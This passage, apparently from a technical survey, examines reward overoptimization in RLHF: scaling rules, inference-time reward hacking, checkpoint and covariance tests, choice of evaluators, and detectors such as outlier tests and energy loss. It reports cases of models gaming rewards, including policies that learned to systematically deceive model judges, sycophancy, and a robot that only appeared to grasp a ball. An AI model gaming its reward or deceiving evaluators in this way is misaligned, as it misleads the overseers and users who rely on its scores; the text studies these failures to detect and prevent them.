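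The 2022 experiments gave no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. The formula combines two limits. A policy that stays close to π0 can't gain much, however good the reward model. And M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the labels can't identify a response better than the best of those. Once K passes about log M, moving further from π0 brings no more improvement.

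Tests of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. The score for each proxy was the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. A curve in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this score when the labels followed the gold scores exactly, and about 95% to 96% when random noise had changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M fits about equally well, so the data don't settle the exact form, though they rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. Adding comparisons therefore raises the score slowly, since √log M increases by only 40% as M goes from 600 to 300,000.

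The theory explains why gains stop, but not why quality falls afterwards. In the proof, the proxy is the average true reward given the labels, and optimizing that proxy harder never lowers the true reward on average. A decline requires a proxy with more systematic errors. The experiments used only best-of-n and reweighted samples, not trained policies or human preferences. The largest n corresponds to about 8 nats, which is less than log M for any dataset above about 3,000 comparisons. The results are therefore better evidence about the height of the peak than about where to stop optimizing.

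The same rise and fall appears with newer models. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate it. When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning first, policies trained on those scores received rising scores from the smaller judge and falling scores from the gold judge.

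The exact shape of the true-reward curve is less certain because it depends on where the proxy's errors are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates an example with a few possible outputs, where the proxy overrates some rare, poor ones. As λ = 1/β increases, the optimum's true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at λ = 20. With a different proxy, whose largest error is on a common output, even a restricted form of optimization reached a proxy reward of 0.87 but a true reward of only 0.04.

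### Reward hacking at inference time

Selecting among samples can exploit a reward model even if nobody trains the policy. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study this for best-of-n and two variants of it:

- Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λr), so a small λ makes the choice less aggressive.
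- Best-of-Poisson is best-of-n with a random n, equal to 1 plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. If proxy scores are spread uniformly, its KL is within about 0.007 nats of the optimum with the same average proxy reward.

The paper's main theorem states that as optimization gets stronger, the average true reward either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once, so it could rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper calls reward hacking inevitable, but its theorem allows steady improvement.

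The theorem is also too general as stated. Suppose a response has a true reward of 1 if its proxy score is between the 50th and 70th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward of best-of-n is then 0.20 at n = 1, 0.24 at n = 2, 0.02 at n = 20 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The claim does hold for best-of-n if true reward, averaged at each proxy percentile, has a single peak. That is plausible for a reward model that is mostly right but overrates some of its top-scoring outputs. Still, one observed decline in true reward doesn't rule out a later rise.

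Their method for avoiding the decline, HedgeTune, converts proxy scores to percentiles and solves for the setting at which the average true reward stops changing. For soft best-of-n, this is where the covariance between true reward and proxy percentile reaches zero, which is the earlier covariance test applied to percentiles. The method needs true scores for a calibration set, so it still requires an independent evaluator.

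In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the highest-scoring responses. With errors in the top 5%, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They also trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs labeled by a larger reward model, in some cases with 25% of the labels wrong. When hacking appeared, they could choose n or λ to keep the true reward near its peak. The best choice was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy, when the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout.

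Best-of-n can also test a reward model before anyone trains a policy on it. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) describes an efficient way to do this with 256 responses per prompt. The method scores every response with both the proxy and the evaluator, then ranks the responses from lowest to highest proxy score. The response at rank i is the best of n randomly chosen responses with probability C(i−1, n−1)/C(256, n), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. Averaging the evaluator's scores with these weights for each n gives the quality curve up to n = 256, or about 4.5 nats of KL divergence. If quality already falls within that range, training against the same reward is risky.

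### Testing saved checkpoints

For a trained policy, the equivalent test uses checkpoints from the run:

1. Save the reference policy and perhaps ten checkpoints. Without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so evenly spaced steps give roughly even spacing in √KL.
2. Choose several hundred prompts that the run did not train on, and use the same ones for every checkpoint. Sample several responses to each at the training temperature.
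3. Score the same responses with the proxy and with the evaluator. Subtract the reference policy's average from each so that both curves start at zero.
4. Estimate each checkpoint's KL from its own responses, using the probability of the whole response.
5. Plot both averages against √KL, and find the checkpoint with the highest evaluator score.
6. Resample the prompts with replacement a thousand times and repeat the last step each time. The spread of the winning checkpoints shows how uncertain the turning point is.

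The highest of ten noisy averages tends to overestimate its true value, so a later fall from it may be partly luck. Picking the peak using half of the prompts and measuring the fall on the other half avoids this.

The peak is usually hard to locate because the curve is flat near it. Under the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning, the gain stays within 5% of its maximum while the KL is between about 0.5 and 1.8 times its value at the peak. Stopping anywhere in that range is reasonable, and a smaller KL usually leaves more diversity. It is more useful to determine whether the last checkpoint is clearly worse than the peak.

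*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is a good example of what to record. Every 50 steps, it measures the KL and how often the proxy and the gold model agree on which of two responses from the current policy is better. It also reports how often the gold model prefers the policy's outputs to reference responses. However, pairwise agreement ignores the size of the reward gaps, so a proxy that orders 60% of pairs correctly can still lower quality if the pairs it gets wrong have the largest gaps.

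Small evaluation sets can leave the answer open. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a legal reasoning model during GRPO training.

| Training step | Logged KL | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.35 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.34 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.09 | 33% |

The pattern looks like exploitation, but with 84 examples the drop from 50% to 44% could easily be chance. If we treat the measurements as independent, the 95% interval for the drop from 50% to 33% runs from about 2 to 31 percentage points. A comparison on 320 examples before and after the full run confirmed the decline. Accuracy fell by 43 points, with 141 examples going from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The logged KL, which may be a per-token average, was tiny throughout these early steps, so a rule triggered only by a large KL would have missed the early decline.

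### Estimating the covariance within prompts

The checkpoint test compares averages over a run. The covariance test described earlier needs responses from only one policy. Draw m responses to each prompt, score them with both the proxy and the evaluator, and compute

c = Σ (r_i − r̄)·(V_i − V̄)/(m − 1)

for each prompt, where r̄ and V̄ are the averages for that prompt. Then average c over the prompts. The sign shows whether tilting the policy slightly further toward r would raise or lower quality.

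The table gives an example with three prompts and four responses to each.

| Prompt | Proxy scores | Evaluator scores | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7, 8, 7 | 9, 8, 8, 7 | −0.33 |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 4 | 6, 5, 4, 5 | −0.67 |
| C | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.33 |

For prompt B, the response with the lowest proxy score is one point below the average proxy score and one point above the average evaluator score. The response with the highest proxy score is one point above the proxy average and one point below the evaluator average. Multiplying each response's two deviations and adding the products gives −2, and dividing by 3 gives −0.67. The average over the three prompts is −0.22, which suggests that this policy is past its turning point. The proxy scores have an average within-prompt variance of 0.67, so each extra point of proxy reward would lower quality by about a third of a point.

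Three prompts are far too few to rely on this result. A bootstrap interval should resample whole prompts, because responses to the same prompt are not independent. Here the 95% interval runs from −0.67 to 0.33, which includes every value in the last column. With 300 prompts and the same average and spread, it would run from about −0.28 to −0.16.

If we ignored the prompts and correlated all twelve pairs of scores, the result would be 0.90. Both the proxy and the evaluator score the answers to prompt A highly and the answers to prompt C poorly, which hides that they rank the answers to the same prompt differently. Training can change the answers but not the prompts, so only comparisons within each prompt matter. The proxy's score differences between prompts may also be meaningless, because preference labels determine only the differences between answers to the same prompt.

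A judge's correlation with true quality across all responses can overstate how well it ranks responses to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores for four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation was 0.47 over all responses but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest captured 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given over a random one. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. These figures imply that agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the overall 0.47.

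### When little is left to rank

The covariance also shrinks when a policy narrows, whether or not the reward is accurate. In the earlier example with four responses, the policy at β = 0.1 gives a response other than the first about once in 22,000 samples. The covariance is about 0.00005 when the reward is accurate and −0.00007 when it is flawed. With a realistic number of samples, every response would be the same, so both estimates and the widths of their bootstrap intervals would be zero. This could be mistaken for a precise finding that quality has stalled.

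The within-prompt variance of the proxy scores is worth checking before interpreting the covariance. If the variance is large and the covariance is close to zero, the proxy's ranking of responses has little to do with quality. If both are close to zero, the scores vary too little to show whether the proxy tracks quality. Dividing the covariance by the variance doesn't solve this, because the ratio becomes extremely noisy when almost all responses get the same score.

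*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that low reward variance also slows training. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to produce, both the proxy reward and the true reward rise slowly, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. The paper's lower bound on training time grows as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance multiplies the bound by ten. So if the true and proxy rewards have stalled together, slow training due to low variance may be the reason.

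For a policy that has almost collapsed, it's better to compare its usual response with alternatives from π0 or an earlier checkpoint. In the flawed case, the evaluator would give the usual response 0.5 and the second response 2, which reveals the problem, while in the accurate case the usual response would score higher. The checkpoint test also works here because it compares averages, which doesn't require variety within the final policy.

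These comparisons include responses from other policies, so they don't replace the covariance while the policy still varies. Razin and colleagues recommend measuring a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own outputs to the training prompts, because accuracy on a standard benchmark can mislead when the benchmark's responses differ from the policy's.

### Choosing an independent evaluator

No evaluator measures V perfectly. If its score is V + e, where e is its error, the estimated covariance is on average

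Cov(V, r) + Cov(e, r)

Evaluator errors that are unrelated to the proxy reward average out and only widen the confidence interval. This is an advantage over correlation, which random errors push toward zero. Collecting more samples doesn't remove errors that the evaluator shares with the proxy, so a noisy evaluator that makes different mistakes from the proxy can be more useful than an accurate one that makes the same mistakes.

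For example, suppose the proxy adds 1 point for every extra 100 words and the evaluator adds half a point. If response length has a standard deviation of 100 words within a prompt and is otherwise unrelated to the scores, this shared length bias adds 0.5 to the covariance. A true covariance of −0.2 would then be measured as 0.3, and the investigator would recommend more training when less would be better.

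**Verifiers** are usually the best choice where a correct answer exists. In *Better Call Reward*, the policy's answers became longer and used more citations and legal jargon as accuracy fell. A judge who associated these features with competence could have concluded that the model was improving, but tone does not affect an exact check against an answer key. The evaluator should still differ from the verifier used in training, for example by running a new set of tests on a program. A language model that compares answers with a key is less reliable than an exact check. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that such models often accept responses that contain no real answer.

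**A second reward model** takes little enough compute to score every checkpoint. Lambert describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one, and scored the policy with both. A gap between the two scores reveals errors specific to one half of the data, but not biases common to both halves, such as a preference for long answers. Agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than disagreement, as it was with the retrained reward models.

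**Model judges** can follow detailed instructions and score many kinds of output. They work better when they compare two responses directly than when they score each one separately. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge used only about 20 different scores, so about two thirds of pairs tied. In a separate test on pairs, asking the judge which response was better reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement it captured from 21% to 61%. Some easy control pairs inflated these figures, and the advantage was less consistent when the judge chose among four responses.

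Model judges are known to favor longer responses. Lambert mentions a 7-billion-parameter model that appeared to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark scored by a model judge, but did not perform as well in real use. AlpacaEval later added a correction for length. An investigator can similarly compare responses of about the same length, though this does not remove any other biases that the judge and the reward model share.

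**Human ratings** are the closest thing to a direct measurement of V when V means human preference. They are expensive and noisy, but the noise mostly widens the confidence interval. The bigger problem is that the reward model also learned from people, so the policy may have learned to exploit weaknesses that new raters share.

This has probably happened in practice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention an early experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Users in A/B tests preferred the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew for sycophancy, perhaps because agreement is pleasant in a single conversation. In April 2025, a chat version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. According to Lambert, its answers were long, enthusiastic and full of emoji, and the released version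 later ranked far lower.

The robotic hand is the clearest of these cases, because whether it held the ball is a matter of fact. Voters on Chatbot Arena may have liked the style, in which case their votes accurately reported what they wanted. We can't tell from these three cases how often optimized outputs mislead careful raters. Giving raters an answer key, sources to check and enough time should reduce the risk, but would also mean fewer ratings. Asking separately whether an answer is correct and whether it is pleasant to read also helps, because tone can hide mistakes when the two are combined.

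A strong evaluator can fail just as the proxy does. In experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring did very well with the gold judge on both training and test prompts. A checkpoint plot would have shown the proxy and gold scores rising together. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the judges systematically instead of doing what users asked. The deception worked even though the gold judge's instructions included a rule against adversarial outputs. It also carried over to GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, where a policy trained from Llama 3.1 8B won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

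The training judges had learned from the gold judge's scores and reasoning, which probably made the gold judge's weaknesses easier to find. An evaluator should therefore have no part in producing the training labels, and two evaluators of different kinds are safer than one. If an answer key or a human rater disagrees with a model judge about whether quality rose or fell, reading fifty outputs from the first and last checkpoints will often show why.

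## Reading warning signs inside the reward model and the policy

Independent evaluators cost money and can share the proxy reward's weaknesses, so several research groups have looked for signs of exploitation that a developer can compute from the reward model or the policy without new quality labels. Such a detector is useful to a developer whose policy has narrowed only if it does not flag warranted narrowing. The published tests mostly measure instead whether the detector separates responses that look hacked from responses that look normal.

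### Outliers in a compressed reward model

A standard reward model turns a response into a long vector of numbers and computes a score from it. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, added an information bottleneck, a latent vector s that should keep only what helps to predict people's preferences. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, training maximizes

log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) − c·[KL(p(s|y_w)‖N(0, I)) + KL(p(s|y_l)‖N(0, I))]

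The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry fit. The second penalizes every detail that s carries about a response, because a latent vector that ignored the text could follow the standard normal distribution N(0, I) without penalty. The weight c sets the strength of the penalty, so s keeps a detail only if it improves label prediction enough to offset the penalty it adds. This should remove accidental patterns, but not a habit of the annotators. If they favor long answers, length predicts their choices, and training favors keeping it in s.

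One 2024 simulation used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label the training pairs. With a standard 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold score fell late in training while the proxy score rose. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, even when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels. They also noticed that overoptimized policies produced many outliers in InfoRM's latent space, and proposed a Cluster Separation Index to measure how far the trained policy's responses had moved from those of the reference policy π0.

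A later version, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaces this index with a statistical test. It estimates the mean μ and covariance Σ of s over reference responses, and then computes the squared Mahalanobis distance of each new response:

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ·Σ⁻¹·(s − μ)

This distance counts a deviation as large if reference responses vary little in that direction. Suppose s has two independent components, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 among reference responses. A response that deviates by 3 in the first component has D² = 2.25, and about a third of reference responses lie at least that far out. A deviation of 3 in the second component gives D² = 36, which fewer than one in ten million would reach. If the latent vectors are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives each response a p-value. The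 Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the trained policy's responses with a p-value below a cutoff such as 0.01.

Miao and colleagues tested this on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on fifteen datasets. MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply in runs that used a standard reward model. Hacked responses had much larger distances than normal ones. In the comparison on Llama 2 7B, Euclidean and cosine distance did not separate hacked from normal responses, and outliers in a standard reward model's own latent space were not reliably hacked responses.

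GPT-4 labeled the responses behind these results by checking them for known symptoms of exploitation: excessive caution, missing the point of the request, and verbose or repetitive text. This makes the test scalable, but the labels can be wrong because they rely on how exploitation usually looks. A response can be wordy without gaining reward for its wordiness, and a flattering answer that the reward model overrates may show none of these symptoms.

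The 1% cutoff also needs checking on ordinary data. Before testing, the method discards reference responses outside a high-probability region so that the rest look more normally distributed. If it estimates the covariance from only the remaining responses, the estimate will be too small. In one dimension, discarding the outer 5% would then flag about 2.5% of reference responses as outliers instead of 1%.

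### What a perfect reward does to the outlier rate

MOP averages a score over single responses, so repetition alone doesn't raise it. A policy that always gives one typical response to each prompt would have a MOP near zero. But warranted sharpening usually also moves the policy toward better responses, which can raise MOP.

Suppose that, for one prompt, the latent vectors of π0's responses are normally distributed, as the test assumes, and the reward is a linear function of them, as Miao and colleagues assume in one of their proofs. The reward-tilted optimum then has the same covariance as π0 but a shifted mean, and the squared Mahalanobis length of the shift is exactly 2·KL(π_λ‖π0). The expected MOP therefore depends only on this divergence and the number of latent dimensions.

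| KL of the optimum (nats) | MOP with 2 latent dimensions | MOP with 100 latent dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 8% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 35% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 17% |

A perfect reward and a flawed one give the same MOP at the same divergence, so under these assumptions the test is an indirect measure of KL.

The real data are more encouraging than this calculation. Responses that GPT-4 labeled as normal stayed close to the reference cluster after training, and policies trained with InfoRM improved, as judged by GPT-4, while their MOP stayed low. The difference may arise because pooling many prompts widens the reference distribution, which makes a shift on any one prompt harder to see, and because real rewards need not be linear. The low MOP is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence for the runs that also penalized Mahalanobis distance during training, because the penalty directly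 limits MOP.

### Disagreement among reward models

Another approach measures how much the scores of several reward models vary for the same response, as in the earlier check for near ties. Disagreement should be large where the preference data provide little information. In the linear case, many sets of weights fit the labels almost equally well, and the largest gap between their scores for a response is proportional to its Mahalanobis distance, √(sᵀ·Σ⁻¹·s), where s is the response's latent vector measured from the mean. Miao and colleagues use this relation to argue that penalizing the distance amounts to assuming the worst case among the reward models that fit the data.

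For example, suppose the preference data contain many long and short answers but very few emoji. Five reward models might all learn that 100 extra words are worth about 0.5 points, with estimates from 0.45 to 0.55, while their estimates for one emoji run from −0.5 to 0.5. An answer with 400 extra words then gains between 1.8 and 2.2 points, but an answer with ten emoji gains or loses up to 5 points, depending on the model. This disagreement flags the emoji. It would not flag length if annotators had wrongly favored longer answers and the policy were exploiting that error, because all five models would reward the extra words by similar amounts.

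Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble measures how precisely the preference data determine a score, not whether the score is right. It can also be a false alarm, since the models may disagree about a correct but unusual solution because the preference data contained nothing like it.

Recent results suggest that disagreement between ensemble members adds less than one might expect. The 2025 InfoRM paper compares policies trained with a single reward model and with three kinds of ensemble: one that averages the scores, one that takes the lowest score, and one that lowers the average when the members disagree. The table gives an InfoRM policy's win rate against each of these policies on a test set of requests for help. Ties count as half a win, and a lower win rate means a stronger opponent.

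| Model | Single reward model | Average | Lowest score | Average less a penalty for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72% | 67% | 63% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 83% | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79% | 56% | 64% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60% | 58% | 57% | 59% |

All the ensembles did better than a single reward model. But using the disagreement between reward models clearly beat plain averaging only for Llama 2, and only by taking the lowest score. For Mistral and Qwen, it did worse than averaging. If disagreement identified exploitation well, training against it should help more consistently. The comparison is indirect because the ensembles were not compared head to head, and it relies on GPT-4 as the judge. It also doesn't measure how often disagreement flags good responses.

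### Hidden states of the policy

A language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, used these vectors to compare overoptimized responses with normal ones. For each of 100 prompts, they manually sorted responses produced during reinforcement learning into eight that showed overoptimization and eight that did not. They then ran each response through Llama 3 8B, averaged the last layer's hidden states over its tokens, and compared the averages using cosine similarity.

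The average similarity was 0.67 between two overoptimized responses, 0.75 between two normal ones, and 0.45 between an overoptimized response and a normal one.

The overoptimized responses had less similar hidden states than the normal ones, with an average similarity of 0.67 compared with 0.75. These figures don't support the idea that overoptimized responses resemble one another because the policy has become less diverse. An alarm triggered by high similarity would have flagged the normal responses instead. If a policy moved gradually from normal to overoptimized responses, its average similarity would fall from 0.75 to about 0.58 when half the responses were overoptimized, then rise to 0.67. A healthy increase in variety could cause the same initial fall.

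The low similarity across the two groups is the more promising signal, but a developer can use it only if they already know which responses are overoptimized. The similarity also depends on how people sorted the responses. The paper describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies, and a policy that apologized until training collapsed. If people sorted the responses mainly by whether they contained apologies, the hidden states may have separated apologetic text from other text.

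Another experiment in the paper suggests that false alarms would be common. Huang and colleagues compared the hidden states of 100 preferred and 100 rejected responses from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset. Pairs with the same label were more alike than pairs with different labels, and the gap grew in deeper layers. The hidden states differed between better and worse responses even though no policy had exploited anything, so a policy that had learned to give better responses would probably shift them too.

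The hidden states of the same text changed considerably during training. Comparisons between checkpoints should therefore use hidden states from one fixed model for all the texts, to avoid mixing changes in the responses with changes in the network.

Huang and colleagues feed the policy's hidden states into the reward model, which they keep updating during training, rather than using similarity as a warning sign. This raised length-controlled win rates on a chat benchmark by 2.9 to 6.1 percentage points over one standard algorithm, so hidden states do seem to carry information about preferences. But each update treats the response with the highest current score as the better one, so if apologies already score highest, the update trains the reward model to keep favoring them.

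### Energy loss in the last layer

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang et al., 2025) proposes a signal that needs only the policy's forward pass. The "energy" of a hidden state is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A layer's energy loss is its input energy minus its output energy, averaged over the tokens of a response. If the last layer's input has energy 1,000 and its output has energy 800, the loss for that token is 200.

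The researchers trained four open models on dialogue and summarization. Energy loss in the last layer rose steadily during reinforcement learning, mainly because the output vectors shrank. It rose more for responses that GPT-4 labeled as hacked, using a list of known hacking behaviors, than for the others. People agreed with more than 95% of GPT-4's labels, which is good evidence that GPT-4 applied the list sensibly, but it isn't good evidence that the list is complete.

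A measure that rises steadily throughout training is hard to use as a detector, because it also rises early on, when quality usually improves. The paper treats only an "excessive" increase as a sign of hacking, so a developer would have to determine what counts as excessive for each model. Late in a run, almost anything that grows with the number of training steps will correlate with hacking.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect a link. With X as the prompt, Y as the response and ΔE as the energy loss, it proves that

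I(X; Y) ≤ E[(ΔE(X) + α)²]/(2σ²) + log √(2πσ²)

where I(X; Y) is the mutual information between prompt and response, σ is a constant, and α is the average energy coming out of the layer minus the average energy going in. According to the paper, a higher energy loss lowers the right side as long as it stays below −α, so responses depend less on the prompt. A reply that would fit any prompt is a typical sign of hacking.

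This argument has a gap, because raising the energy loss by the same amount on every prompt doesn't change the bound. α is defined as minus the average energy loss, so the expectation on the right is the variance of the energy loss across prompts. Even if the bound did fall, the mutual information could already have been far below it.

The same expression also bounds the entropy of the responses, and Miao and colleagues conclude that penalizing energy loss works somewhat like an entropy bonus. If the theory holds as they read it, a large energy loss goes with low output entropy, whatever the cause. Warranted sharpening also lowers entropy, so a large energy loss wouldn't by itself distinguish reward exploitation from warranted sharpening. The bound on mutual information follows from the bound on entropy, since mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the pooled responses.

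The experiments are more informative than the theorem. Energy loss was associated with weaker dependence on the prompt, which the paper measures by how much harder a response is to predict without the prompt. But a policy that correctly declines dangerous requests in one standard sentence would also score low on this measure. Adding a penalty on changes in energy loss produced a Llama 3 8B policy that, on a general set of instructions, beat ordinary PPO in 68% of comparisons (20% ties) and PPO with a KL penalty in 51% (29% ties). Quality can therefore improve without a large energy loss, so monitoring energy loss would not flag every good run, but the result doesn't show how many it would flag.

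### Familiar and unfamiliar outputs

Most of these detectors assume that legitimate sharpening chooses among outputs the reference policy already produced, while exploitation moves to outputs it rarely or never produced, where the reward model had little data. Some evidence supports this. Heavily overoptimized models produce unfamiliar outputs, such as garbled text and odd stock phrases, and reward models disagree more as a policy drifts.

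But familiarity and quality are separate questions, and all four combinations occur.

| | Familiar to the reference policy | Unfamiliar to the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Better by the true reward** | Naming the right president every time. No alarm. | A correct proof by a rare method. False alarm. |
| **Worse by the true reward** | Padding, flattery. Missed. | Garbled text, repeated stock phrases. Correct alarm. |

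In the flawed case with four responses, the reference policy already produced the overrated emoji joke a quarter of the time, so training could exploit the reward completely without producing any new outputs. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy is a likely real example, since a model can agree with a user in ordinary sentences.

Narrowing can even hide exploitation. Suppose reference answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, and the reward model overvalues length. After training, the policy's answers average about 290 words with a standard deviation of 20. An outlier test at the 1% level flags answers longer than about 355 words, which the trained policy writes less than once in a thousand times. The test therefore flags the trained policy less often than the reference policy.

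A test on single responses misses exploitation that stays in the normal range. Comparing averages would catch the change, because the mean of 100 such answers lies 15 standard errors above the reference mean. But the same comparison would also flag a policy whose answers had grown longer because users needed the detail, since a test on the whole distribution reacts to any change, good or bad.

Legitimate improvements can also be rare under π0. If the only correct solution to a problem appears once in 1,000 samples, a reference set of 500 responses has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. A policy that has learned the solution will then look out of distribution, and in a sense it is, but training should cause this shift if the verifier is sound.

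So it seems better to treat these signals as showing where the reward model is extrapolating, and to use them to decide which outputs to send to an independent evaluator first. The evaluator should also get a sample of ordinary-looking outputs, because any padding or flattery will show up there.

### A control with matched entropy

To find out whether a detector responds to exploitation or only to narrowing, one needs a policy that has narrowed just as much for good reasons. A verifier makes this possible:

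1. Choose prompts with checkable answers, and train one policy on them with a trustworthy verifier.
2. Train a second policy from the same starting model on the same prompts, with a reward that contains a known flaw, such as extra points for apologies.
3. Confirm with separate tests that accuracy rose in the first run and stalled or fell in the second.
4. Pick a checkpoint from each run with the same average entropy within prompts.
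5. Apply the detector to both, with the same reference responses and a threshold fixed in advance.

The share of responses flagged in the verifier run is the detector's false-alarm rate under warranted sharpening. If the detector flags 40% of responses in the flawed run and 38% in the verifier run, it is mostly measuring narrowing or drift. If the verifier rate is only 2%, the detector is picking up something that entropy doesn't show. Using the same prompts in both runs matters, because a difference between hacked chat responses and verified mathematics could come from the subject alone. Repeating the comparison at matched KL is also useful, because two policies with the same entropy can be at very different distances from π0, and a detector may respond to that distance.

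A detector needs a low false-alarm rate to be useful. Suppose 5% of a policy's responses are exploitative, and the detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Only about a third of the flagged responses would be exploitative. Confirming that the rate is low takes many prompts, since zero false alarms on 100 independent prompts is still consistent with a true rate of 3%.

None of the experiments in this section includes such a control. The closest is the finding that improving InfoRM policies had low MOP, but that comparison didn't match policies on entropy or KL, and the same kind of judge supplied both the quality ratings and the hacking labels. Someone may have run the control elsewhere, but we can't tell from these results how often the detectors would flag warranted sharpening.

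Detectors that use only the text, such as MOP and ensemble disagreement, can be tested with less compute and no reinforcement learning. One can sample responses from π0, keep those that pass the verifier, and choose one per prompt at random. These responses imitate the output of a policy that is always right and has no entropy within prompts, so any alarm they trigger is false. Energy loss depends on the trained policy's weights, so testing it requires the full pair of runs.

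## Testing the cause and choosing a repair

Narrowing, drift and exploitation often appear together in the same run, so a warning sign can't show which caused the others. An investigator can get stronger evidence by changing one suspected cause, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the results. The four causes should produce different results, but the investigator can only tell the causes apart by judging quality as well as variety.

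### Changing one thing at a time

| Change | Warranted sharpening | Coverage loss | Noise-driven choice | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random seed, same reward | Same favorites | Favorites may change | Same favorites | Same flaw returns |
| Reward model trained on other data | Same favorites, quality still high | Narrows again | Favorites often change, quality stays the same | Quality rises, unless the new model shares the flaw |
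| Larger β | Variety returns, quality falls | Lost outputs return slowly or not at all | Tied outputs even out, quality stays the same | Quality rises |
| Suspected feature removed from the reward | No gain, or quality falls | Little change | Favorites may change | Feature fades, quality rises |
| Higher sampling temperature | Variety rises, quality falls | Variety rises and quality holds, if alternatives survive | Variety rises and quality holds, if alternatives survive | Favorite stays the same, flaw remains |

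The repeat with a new seed should come first, because training can settle on one of several tied answers by chance. Otherwise, an investigator could credit a new reward model with a change that a new seed would have produced anyway.

The earlier check only rescored existing outputs with retrained reward models. Training a policy against a new reward model can also reveal that model's own flaws, because the policy can learn to exploit them. The new scores need the same spread within prompts as the old ones, or the effective β changes too. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) attributes the disappearance of correct answers during training to the optimization dynamics, not the pass/fail reward, so a new verifier is unlikely to help when this happens.

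Raising β is the easiest change to make, but quality should be measured afterwards. In the example with four responses, raising β from 0.1 to 1 restores most of the optimum's entropy whether or not the reward is accurate, but it lowers the average true reward if the reward is accurate and raises it if the reward is flawed.

For a noise-driven choice, the formula for the optimum predicts how much the odds should change. An accidental reward gap of 0.2 gives odds of 55 to 1 at β = 0.05 and 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.2. Exactly tied outputs should keep their reference ratio at every β. If a larger β brings one of them back, the first run did not reach its optimum. The new run should start from π0, because a policy that never samples an answer can't learn to give it more often. Even then, recovery may be partial, since the forward KL fell much more slowly than the reverse KL when Huang, Wu and colleagues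 raised β.

### Removing a suspected feature

Length is a common suspect. Annotators often prefer longer answers, and a policy can learn to pad. In *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the researchers built a reward model with two outputs, a quality score and a length score, computed from the same internal features. The sum of the two had to predict annotators' choices under the Bradley–Terry model. Training also minimized

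|ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length)

where ρ is the correlation across a training batch. This pushes the length score to follow length and the quality score to ignore it. A further term kept the weights of the two outputs at right angles. The researchers then discarded the length score and trained policies on the quality score alone.

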